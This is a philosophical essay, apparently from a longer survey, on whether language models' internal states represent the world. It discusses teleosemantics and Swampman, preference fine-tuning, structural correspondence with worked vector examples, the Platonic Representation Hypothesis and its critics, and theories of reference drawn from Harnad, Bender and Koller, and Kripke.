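In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it would not recognise anyone, because it had never met them, and would not mean anything by the sounds it made.

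Teleosemantic theories also seem to imply that none of Swampman's states represents anything, because he has no history of selection to give them functions. Many people find this hard to believe. If he opens the fridge and takes out the milk, we would naturally say he thought there was milk there, and his brain contains everything that would explain the same action in Davidson's case.

Millikan accepts the result and adds that Swampman's heart has no function either. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts really are, like the theory that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks like water and isn't H₂O, but this does not refute the chemistry. Shea thinks Swampman would soon acquire contents, once he began to learn from the results of his actions. These replies make the result easier to accept, though a critic may still say that Swampman's first trip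 to the fridge needs the same explanation as his tenth.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the example to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. In their view, this "Swamp LLM" would produce the same text as the trained model but would represent nothing, because there would be no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct. In a second case, the original model was trained to predict text and then fine-tuned, while another model reaches the same weights by luck through text prediction alone. The two models would then share only the contents that prediction can supply.

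Researchers who examined the hypothetical Swamp LLM and its trained counterpart would find the same numbers in both and could run the same experiments on them. So on this view, researchers cannot establish that a network's states represent anything by examining the network alone, because they also need to know how it was trained. An ordinary copy of a trained model does not raise this difficulty, since its weights result from the original's training.

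### Five senses of grounding and two conditions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes its name from a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. He asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, when each entry leads only to more Chinese. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in five senses:

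- Referential grounding connects a representation of dogs to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptual or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure that they are using "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

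They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. Connecting the word "dog" to an image of a dog helps only if the image is already about dogs. The same objection applies to Harnad's solution, which was to connect symbols to sensory representations. They make a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in reasoning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the sense that matters, but denies that they have shown that language models have it.

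On this account, referential grounding has two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet on this account, because training text written by people who deal with dogs carries information about dogs. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them.

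Most of the argument rests on the second condition, since any such state also carries information about the text. A language model seems at first to fail this condition, because its training rewards predicting tokens. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply to the charge that models cannot represent the world because they only learn to predict words. They call predicting tokens the model's proximate function, and distinguish it from ultimate functions that the model may serve by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately. Similarly, the frog's state need not be about offspring just because natural selection favours reproduction.

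Adding a camera would not be enough to meet the second condition. CLIP, for example, is a model trained to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gave its states any function beyond matching, even though photographs come from real scenes.

### The argument from fine-tuning

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning on human preferences. They describe a simple case in which judges see two answers to each question and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods in it. Developers then train the model on these choices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

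1. This training makes accurate answers more probable.
2. It therefore favours internal states that help the model to give accurate answers.
3. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
4. Some of these states help because they carry information about the world.
5. So they acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent the world when they fail to do so.

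If a state's content comes from what it was selected to do, a model's states can represent the world even if the model is not always accurate. When it invents facts, its states may only be failing at their function.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, which he considers relatively marginal, should make the difference between a model whose states are about the world and one whose states are not. Models are already impressive before fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states with content. This seems right, but a related difficulty remains. Pretraining produces the dog pattern before any judge compares two answers. If fine-tuning leaves the weights behind the pattern alone and only changes how later layers use it, then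 the pattern's contribution to accuracy does not explain why the model has it. This may not matter on Millikan's theory, because she looks at the systems that use a state. It matters more if a function requires that selection produced or preserved the state itself.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model that has only been pretrained might have states that represent things but no beliefs, because truth is not part of the standard for those states. On this account, fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can add truth to that standard and turn some of those states into beliefs.

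### The argument from prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose that an animal shelter's records describe 100 kinds of event, and that the staff have 1,000 ways of wording each. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or it could learn to identify the 100 kinds of event and, separately, how people word things. The second method takes much less capacity and works for new sentences. So training will tend to favour states that track the situations the text describes, and tracking those situations is then the function of those states.

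They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, and their main evidence comes from a model trained on the moves of a board game. They also suggest that a model can take on a task from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, researchers gave models a few pairs of colour words and numerical colour codes, then asked for the codes for other words, such as "cyan". The two authors say that success here depends on how the world is. That is true, but the relevant facts include which colours English speakers call "cyan", so the example does not clearly take the model beyond human usage.

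The shelter example also shows that the argument doesn't account for false records. A record may describe an event that never took place, and the model still has to predict its wording. If 30% of the texts on dogs' eyesight state that dogs see only in black and white, the best predictor will give that statement about a 30% chance of coming next, even though dogs see blues and yellows. A state that tracked only the facts about dogs' eyes would predict these texts worse than one that also tracked what people write about them.

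### Truth, or what people take to be true

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but concludes instead that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. Both sides agree that training can give a state a function, but they disagree about what training selects for, in particular whether an answer succeeds by being true or by seeming true to the people who judge it.

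One can see the difficulty in the formula for Direct Preference Optimization, the training method in Coelho Mollo and Millière's simple case. For each pair of answers, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β [log (P(a)/P₀(a)) − log (P(b)/P₀(b))]).

Here a is the answer the judge preferred and b is the other one. P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability before this training, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends on which answer the judge preferred, not on whether that answer was right. If a judge prefers the answer that dogs see only in black and white, training makes that answer more probable, just as it would if the answer were true.

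Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the false one in 50 of them because of a shared misconception. A state that tracks the truth would favour the rewarded answer 950 times, while one that tracks what the judges believe would favour it all 1,000 times. This is the proximal-distal problem again, with the judges' opinion as the proximal link. The problem is less severe for a frog, because a frog that catches pellets goes hungry however much they look like flies. Its history of selection therefore separates food from what merely looks like food, whereas a language model gets the full reward for an answer that merely looks true.

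Actual judges also respond to things other than accuracy. Mitchell, in a dissertation on language models, observes that annotators often prefer an eloquent answer to a more factual one, which produces models "optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that because people can alter the texts and ratings as they like, nothing guarantees that a model's states represent the world. This argument is weaker. A keeper could also alter what a colony of frogs eats, but the frogs' states get their content from what happened to their ancestors, not from what a keeper might have done.

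A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the judges' beliefs are mostly true, and not by accident. A full explanation of why accurate answers won 950 times would mention the facts as well as the judges, who had looked up or learned those facts. Children also learn much of what they know from adults who approve or correct them, and we do not conclude that a child's thoughts about whales are only thoughts about what the teacher believes. The comparison is good for whales but weaker for dogs, because a child can also look at a dog and will discover some of the teacher's mistakes.

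Selection may also happen across versions of a model. If developers find that their model repeats a misconception about dogs, they can give the judges better instructions and train the next version differently. Truth then affects which states survive even where it did not affect the original ratings. This helps only with errors that somebody discovers. It also makes a state's function depend on what developers intend and believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original content cannot use functions that depend on other states with content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can get its content through people and still have that content without an interpreter. They thus give up the claim that such states are the most basic kind of representation but keep the claim that they are about the world.

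Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, defends a version of teleosemantics on which a state is about whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. This distinguishes accuracy from other kinds of success. If judges reward an answer for its elegance, that reward does not make any state about elegance, because it does not make the state reflect anything more accurately. But Demski's version does not by itself settle whether a state is about the facts or about the judges' beliefs, since the same training may improve its fit to both. It gives the clearest answer when the facts and the judges' beliefs differ and training consistently favours fit to one of them.

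If the ICML paper is right, a model that has learned the black-and-white view from its judges is not necessarily wrong, because its state may correctly represent what people believe. The paper also argues that a system can understand the world without representing it. A model could then be useful for questions about dogs even if its states were about human beliefs, provided those beliefs were mostly true.

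### Rewards that do not depend on a judge

Some training bases the reward on an automatic check instead of a judge's opinion. A model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model gets a reward if the program produces the right results. If the program crashes, the model gets no reward, even if everyone expected the program to work. This makes it much harder to argue that states which help a model predict what a program will do were selected only for tracking human beliefs.

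Training against a check can also leave it unclear what a state was selected to do. Suppose a program is supposed to sort lists, but the tests use only lists of fewer than ten items. A program that sorts only short lists will get the same reward as one that sorts lists of any length, so this training does not distinguish sorting from passing the tests. More varied tests would reduce the ambiguity, much as a pond with both flies and pellets would help to settle what the frog's state is for.

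Running programs also gives a model feedback about programs, not about dogs. The argument would extend to dogs only if the training rewards depended on them. For example, a shelter could ask a model to predict which dogs will get on with which families, and reward it according to how the adoptions turned out. The reward would still rely on somebody's record of the outcome, but a prediction that was right about the dog would earn more reward than one that merely persuaded the staff. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a similar change in recent models that learn to control robots, since training favours states that help the robot succeed at its task. They also warn that what such training picks out may not match any human concept. A state in the shelter's model might track a combination of a dog's age, its breed and how quickly it settles that predicts successful adoptions well but has no name in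 English.

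## Content from shared structure

Informational theories and teleosemantics explain the content of internal states one at a time. According to structural theories of representation, some sets of internal states represent a domain at least partly because relations among the states match relations among the things in the domain. The dots on an unlabelled map represent towns in this way. A single dot could stand for any town, and we can tell which one it stands for only from its position among the other dots.

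This idea appeals to some people who study language models because a model's internal states could share structure with things the model has never encountered. For example, distances between activation vectors in a model that receives only text could match distances between cities.

### Defining a match

Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let D be a set of things with a relation S among them. Suppose that a function f assigns a thing in D to each state in V. The function preserves structure if, for any two states a and b,

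R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, calls such a function a homomorphism. It is an isomorphism if it also assigns a different thing to each state and covers everything in D. Mallory used to require something closer to an isomorphism but now thinks a homomorphism is enough, because a system might have two states for the same thing. R and S can be quite different relations. For example, distance between vectors might match distance on the ground, similarity between colours or time between events.

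For example, suppose that cities A, B and C lie in that order along a straight coast, and D lies inland. A network has four activation vectors:

- v₁ = (1, 1, 1)
- v₂ = (2.4, 3.8, 3.8)
- v₃ = (3.1, 5.2, 5.2)
- v₄ = (3.9, 3.2, −0.4)

The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For v₁ and v₂, this is √(1.4² + 2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.2. If we pair v₁ with A, v₂ with B, v₃ with C and v₄ with D, the distances compare as follows.

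| Cities | Distance between cities | Distance between their vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 140 km | 4.2 |
| A and C | 210 km | 6.3 |
| A and D | 130 km | 3.9 |
| B and C | 70 km | 2.1 |
| B and D | 150 km | 4.5 |
| C and D | 200 km | 6.0 |

The distance between any two vectors is 0.03 times the number of kilometres between the corresponding cities. The vectors match the cities only in these relations, as none of the entries is a latitude or a longitude, and each vector has three entries where a flat map needs only two coordinates. Since all six distances are different, no other pairing of these vectors with these cities would preserve the ratio.

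A structural representation can be partly wrong. If v₄ were further from the other vectors, the network would represent D in the wrong place, just as a map can misplace one town and still be a map of that coast. But then something other than the structural match must make the vectors represent this coast. Otherwise, we could say that they are a perfect map of four cities somewhere else.

### Russell's structuralism and Newman's objection

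In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of its causes. He assumed that if two of our perceptions differ, their causes differ too. On that assumption, we can infer that the causes are related in a pattern like the one among our perceptions, but not what the causes are like in themselves. Helmholtz had similarly held that sensations can give us an image only of the laws that things obey. Russell thought that a blind person could know the whole of physics but not what colours look like. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, credits Russell with introducing structural realism, the view that science reveals only the structure of reality.

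The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that if we know only the structure of the causes of our perceptions, we know almost nothing about them. Any collection of things can have any structure, as long as it has enough members.

To see why, call two of the vectors above "near" if they are less than 4.8 units apart. Four of the six pairs are near: v₁ and v₂, v₁ and v₄, v₂ and v₃, and v₂ and v₄. Now pair a spoon, a lemon, a kettle and a radio with v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, in that order. Define "kin" as a relation that holds only between the spoon and the lemon, the spoon and the radio, the lemon and the kettle, and the lemon and the radio. Two of the objects are then kin exactly when their vectors are near.

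Given any one-to-one pairing f, we can define a relation S that holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. S then has the same structure as R. The claim that some relation among the causes of our perceptions has a certain structure therefore implies only that there are enough causes for such a pairing.

To specify that he meant real relations, such as distance, and not invented ones, such as kinship, Russell would have to know more about the causes of perceptions than their structure. He accepted Newman's objection in a letter and explained that he had always assumed we also know something about how perceptions and their causes are connected in space and time.

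A match is informative if we specify the relation and the pairing independently. There are 64 possible patterns of near and far among four things. Suppose we decide in advance that "near" means within 160 km for cities, and that v₁ goes with A, v₂ with B, and so on. If all 64 patterns were equally likely, the cities would match the vectors by chance one time in 64. If we can choose the pairing afterwards, 12 of the 64 patterns will match. If we can also choose the relation afterwards, a match is certain. Newman's objection therefore defeats the claim that we know only structure, but comparisons between a network and the world can still be informative.

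### The rat's cognitive map

Even a match with an independently specified relation may be an accident. Distances among the states of a frog's neurons could happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. Most structural theorists therefore require the system to exploit the match, meaning that the match helps explain how the system succeeds at some task.

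Shea develops this idea using the rat's cognitive map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes how it is thought to work. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place that it knows. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections, so activity in one tends to produce activity in the other. The pattern of connections among the cells thus matches the pattern of adjacency among the places. Several models of how rats plan routes make use of this match. In simplified form:

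1. While the rat is planning, the network stops following the rat's actual location.
2. Activity spreads through the strong connections between the cell for the rat's location and the cell for its goal.
3. The shortest chain of cells corresponds to the shortest route.
4. The rat runs through the places that correspond to the cells in that chain.

If these models are right, the rat finds its food because the connections between its cells match the layout of its surroundings. If cells for places on opposite sides of a wall were strongly connected, the rat would set off towards the wall, and we could say its map was wrong. We could pair the same cells with kitchen objects, but no fact about those objects would explain how the rat reaches its food.

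Correlation explains this kind of planning less well. The cell for the goal becomes active while the rat is somewhere else, so its activity at that moment does not correlate with the rat's location. Shea therefore distinguishes exploiting a structural correspondence from exploiting a correlation.

A system can exploit a relation only if something in the system responds to that relation. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to match some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Mallory argues that attention in a language model does respond to relations, because the number it computes from two vectors depends on how they are related. Some older networks compress everything they have processed into a single vector and have no operation that compares one word's vector with another's. On Mallory's view,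 such a network might have states arranged in a useful order, but it would not have structural representations.

If content requires exploitation, structure alone does not determine it. A theory with this requirement also has to explain what counts as success, which Shea does by appealing to the system's history. The structural theory then looks more like an addition to teleosemantics than a rival to it, and it shares the Swampman problem.

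### Williams on language models

Williams asks whether models that receive only text could represent the world in this way. Researchers have found several suggestive matches. The vectors for "country", "town" and "city" lie close together, some way from those for "income", "payment" and "costs". In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard chart that places colours in three dimensions. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers have found matches with dates and geographical locations.

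Williams thinks it would be too quick to conclude from these matches that the models represent colours or places. He sets two further conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** Later processing in the model must respond to the relations among the states.
- **Success relevance:** The model's success at its tasks must depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the world.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024). They gave a model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the model added a particular vector to its activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in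 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment shows that adding the vector matters, but not that the model responds to the relation between two vectors. To do so, the model might have to work out the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, a possibility Williams raises only as speculation.

Success relevance depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard about it yet. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, uses the model's training to decide between these tasks. Pretraining rewards probable text, while fine-tuning on human ratings can reward truth. A model with only pretraining might still exploit a match with the world to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance,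 it could start from the actual capitals and then change the answer.

He proposes a test that uses cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the vectors at some layer to match either the actual capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

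Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) have done part of this for locations. They changed two models' activations to fit a city's real coordinates less well, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they did not try the corresponding change for word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text. He concludes that a text-only model could represent the real world by exploiting a structural correspondence, but that nobody has yet shown that one does.

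I think his test is a good one for pretrained models, because everyone can agree that success for them means predicting the text. The results are harder to interpret for a fine-tuned model, because what counts as better performance depends on whether fine-tuning selected for truth or for the judges' approval.

### When language and the world share a structure

Suppose that a function f pairs a model's states with words and preserves relations, and that another function g pairs the words with things and also preserves relations. Write W for the relation among words. Then for any states a and b,

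R(a, b) if and only if W(f(a), f(b)), if and only if S(g(f(a)), g(f(b))).

If language matches some part of the world, any states that match the language will match that part of the world too. People use "navy" and "indigo" in similar ways partly because the colours are similar. A model's states could match the colours just by matching how people use the words, so we could not tell from the match whether they represent the colours or the use of the words.

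Cases where language and the world differ in structure are more useful. Suppose cities A and C in the earlier example have rival football clubs, so texts mention them together very often even though they are the furthest apart. Vectors that followed the number of joint mentions would put A and C close together. If their vectors are still 6.3 units apart, the model matches the coast better than it matches those counts.

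Someone who thinks the model represents only language can reply that a subtler pattern in the texts has the same structure as the coast. There must be such a pattern, since the model computed its vectors from text, but it may consist of thousands of scattered remarks about train times, day trips and weather. The best explanation of why they fit together is probably that people wrote them about the same coast. This makes the geographical reading more plausible, although we still need something like Williams's test to find out whether the model exploits the match.

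### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects, which here correspond to photographs and sentences. The paper suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

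They compared networks by asking which items each one places close together. To compare a vision network with a language model, they used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the k other images whose vectors were nearest in the vision network. They then listed the k captions nearest to that image's caption in the language model. The alignment score is the average share of the two lists that overlaps:

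score = average over all pairs of (number of items on both lists) / k.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher alignment scores with vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more like one another. But the score between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak alignment. With lists of ten neighbours drawn from 1,024 pairs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, but on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours are the same.

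They also gave a mathematical argument that convergence is possible. Some training methods push the product of two vectors towards the pointwise mutual information of the items they stand for:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5%, and both in 2%, the value is log₂ (0.02/0.005) = 2. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. The value is then also 2 for the images and for the sentences, so networks trained on either will end up with the same structure. Real images and sentences don't meet these conditions. As Huh and colleagues admit, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". But they found that longer and more detailed captions aligned better with images,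 as one would expect from their argument.

### How much of the alignment survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some ways of measuring alignment give larger networks higher scores even when nothing is shared. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' complete tables of similarities. When vectors have many entries and there are few samples, CKA tends to be well above zero even for unrelated vectors. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

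To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that images no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that unrelated pairings rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

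They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refutes it.

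The four cities show how much weaker this is. A and D are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are B and C. If we moved B and C as a pair another 1,000 km down the coast, every city would still have the same nearest neighbour, so two maps could match completely on nearest neighbours and still show the country with different shapes.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative half of this result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best score over all layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

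They also discuss Koepke and colleagues' finding that neighbour overlap collapses when the image set is much larger but the neighbour lists stay the same length. They attribute this at least partly to a change in what the test measures. The ten nearest of a million images are much more alike than the ten nearest of a thousand, so high overlap requires the networks to match on much finer differences.

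### Convergence and content

This kind of alignment avoids the emptiness Newman described because the researchers choose the relation in advance and the captions determine the pairing. Shuffling the captions measures how well arbitrary pairings would match.

Alignment between vision networks and language models also gives some reason to doubt that a language model's structure merely reflects how people use words. Some of the vision networks learned from images without any text, so they cannot have got their structure from word statistics. The shared structure might come from the world that people photograph and write about, or from human interests, since people decide what to photograph and what to say about it.

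Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share structure but deny that this structure must reflect reality. The vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese word has similar neighbours. Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, so the structure is the same across languages and images even though dragons do not exist. Ramidi and Scharp therefore distinguish five claims: that networks share a structure, that the sharing is increasing, that the structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures how reality fundamentally is. Measurements of alignment bear directly only on the first two. The dragon example shows that we need evidence beyond agreement between networks to conclude that a structure reflects the world, but it does not show that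 the structure around "dog" is equally detached from the world.

Agreement also doesn't show that either network uses the shared structure. Researchers compute the lists of neighbours from outside, and a network might do its work without relying on those relations. Landau and Keren suggest asking what networks' activations contribute to particular tasks, instead of whether networks converge in general. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by studying networks that learn to predict the same environment. It reports evidence of convergence, with limits that depend on the networks' architecture.

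Shared structure can nevertheless help determine which state goes with which thing. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision and language models without telling the program which images went with which words. In a small test with ten categories, at best, they matched all ten correctly. A more scalable method classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The program could do this only because the researchers had already chosen the same ten categories, including dogs, for both models. The shared structure then determined which group of vectors went with dogs.

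## Reference inherited from human language

Someone who has never been to Paris can still refer to it, because they learned the name from people with some connection to the city. A language model also gets its words from people. If getting a word this way is enough for the word to refer to something, then "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to Paris. But it would not follow that any of the model's internal states is about Paris.

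### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad called his question about the Chinese dictionary the symbol grounding problem. Classical AI programs manipulate symbols by rules that mention only the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but then, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, Harnad considered their meaning "parasitic" on what is in people's heads. He asked how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself. The dictionary shows why adding more symbols doesn't help:

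1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already understands the words in the definition.
2. A dictionary explains those words only by further definitions.
3. So someone who understands none of the words at the start cannot learn any of them from the dictionary.
4. So at least some words must get their meaning in another way.

Harnad and his co-authors explain in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) that only some words need to get their meaning from something other than definitions. Suppose a dictionary defines "dog" as an animal that barks, "bark" as the sound a dog makes, and "puppy" as a young dog. A reader who knows every word here except these three can't learn them from the definitions alone, but if somebody shows them a dog, they can work out the rest. Harnad and his co-authors ask how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others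 from definitions. They think the meaning of those first words almost certainly comes from our ability to pick things out by sensing and acting.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad was criticising only programs that manipulate symbols, whereas Searle meant his Chinese room argument to apply to neural networks too. But Harnad's argument is easy to extend to a network that receives only text.

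The argument concerns how people come to understand a word, not whether the word refers. The Chinese word for "dog" in the dictionary refers to dogs whether or not the learner knows that it does. A learner who copied a sentence containing the word might well write something true about dogs.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written marks or sounds, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate, such as a request to open a window. To understand e is to recover i from it. Their argument is roughly this:

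1. Meaning relates expressions to what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns things outside language.
2. The training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not provide enough evidence to work out the relation.
4. So a system trained only on such data cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate it with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

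Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. If A described a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asked for suggestions, the octopus could offer only stock praise such as "Cool idea, great job!" If a bear attacked A and she had only some sticks, the octopus could not help her make a weapon. It also could not pick out a coconut from a group of objects.

GPT-2, an early language model, did fail with the bear. When Bender and Koller gave it a version of A's plea in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually give relevant advice in such cases and can discuss the details of an unfamiliar device. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. These models aren't in exactly the octopus's situation, since they have learned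 from far more text than two islanders could produce.

A model that receives only text still cannot pick out a coconut from a group of objects, because it cannot look at them. Systems that also process images can often identify a coconut in a photograph, but they have learned from more than text, so they are not counterexamples.

The successes with bears and catapults leave Bender and Koller with two options. They can say that giving good advice about bears does not require knowing what "bear" refers to, but then conversation is a poor test of their conclusion. Or they can accept that it does, in which case text must provide more evidence about meaning than they thought.

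In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Statistical analysis can uncover variables that are not explicit in the data. For example, researchers have found that the language model BERT encodes parts of speech and which words in a passage refer to the same thing, though nobody had labelled these in its training text. A sceptic can accept this and still object that the relation between words and things is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

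### How a name reaches its bearer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model can learn what they refer to. Their main example is Luke, a logic student who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

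Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. But his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. So his beliefs and experience cannot be what makes his word "Peano" refer to Peano.

Saul Kripke explained such cases by a chain of use. Someone gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers learn it from those people. Luke joined the chain by reading a sentence. Hilary Putnam added that speakers often rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if they point to an elm and say "This is a beech", they are wrong. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because they use it for whatever tree experts call beeches. This view is a form of externalism because it makes reference depend on things outside the speaker's head.

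Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces it. Bender and Koller would emphasise that the model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this form has a history. People have used the word "Peano" to refer to Peano, and this connects the word with him whether or not the model can find out about the connection, which Luke didn't know about either.

They show that a lack of experience or knowledge is no obstacle to reference, and that we should ask instead whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They do not claim to have proved that the model's words refer, but they count its fairly ordinary use of language in its favour. Membership of such a community might also require drawing appropriate inferences, for instance that an elm is a tree, but these rest on relations between words, which a language model should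 be best at learning.

### The ant and the brain in a vat

Putnam argued that looking like a meaningful sign does not make something one. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and was not trying to draw him. Putnam concluded that the line does not depict Churchill, although someone who found it could use it as a picture of him.

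Putnam also imagined creatures that have always been brains in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them experiences like ours. The arrangement exists by chance. When such a brain thinks "There is a tree", a tree seems to it to be there, just as it would to us. But its word "tree" has never had any connection to trees, so Putnam held that the word does not refer to them. For the same reason, the brain could not think that it was a brain in a vat, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats.

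A language model's output depends on how people use words, so it is not an accident like the ant's line. If people had always spelled Peano's name differently, the model would spell it differently too. People who have dealt with trees wrote the text the model receives, so it is not quite like Putnam's brain either. A closer comparison would be a brain in a vat that has spent its life reading letters from people outside and uses their word "tree" when it writes back.

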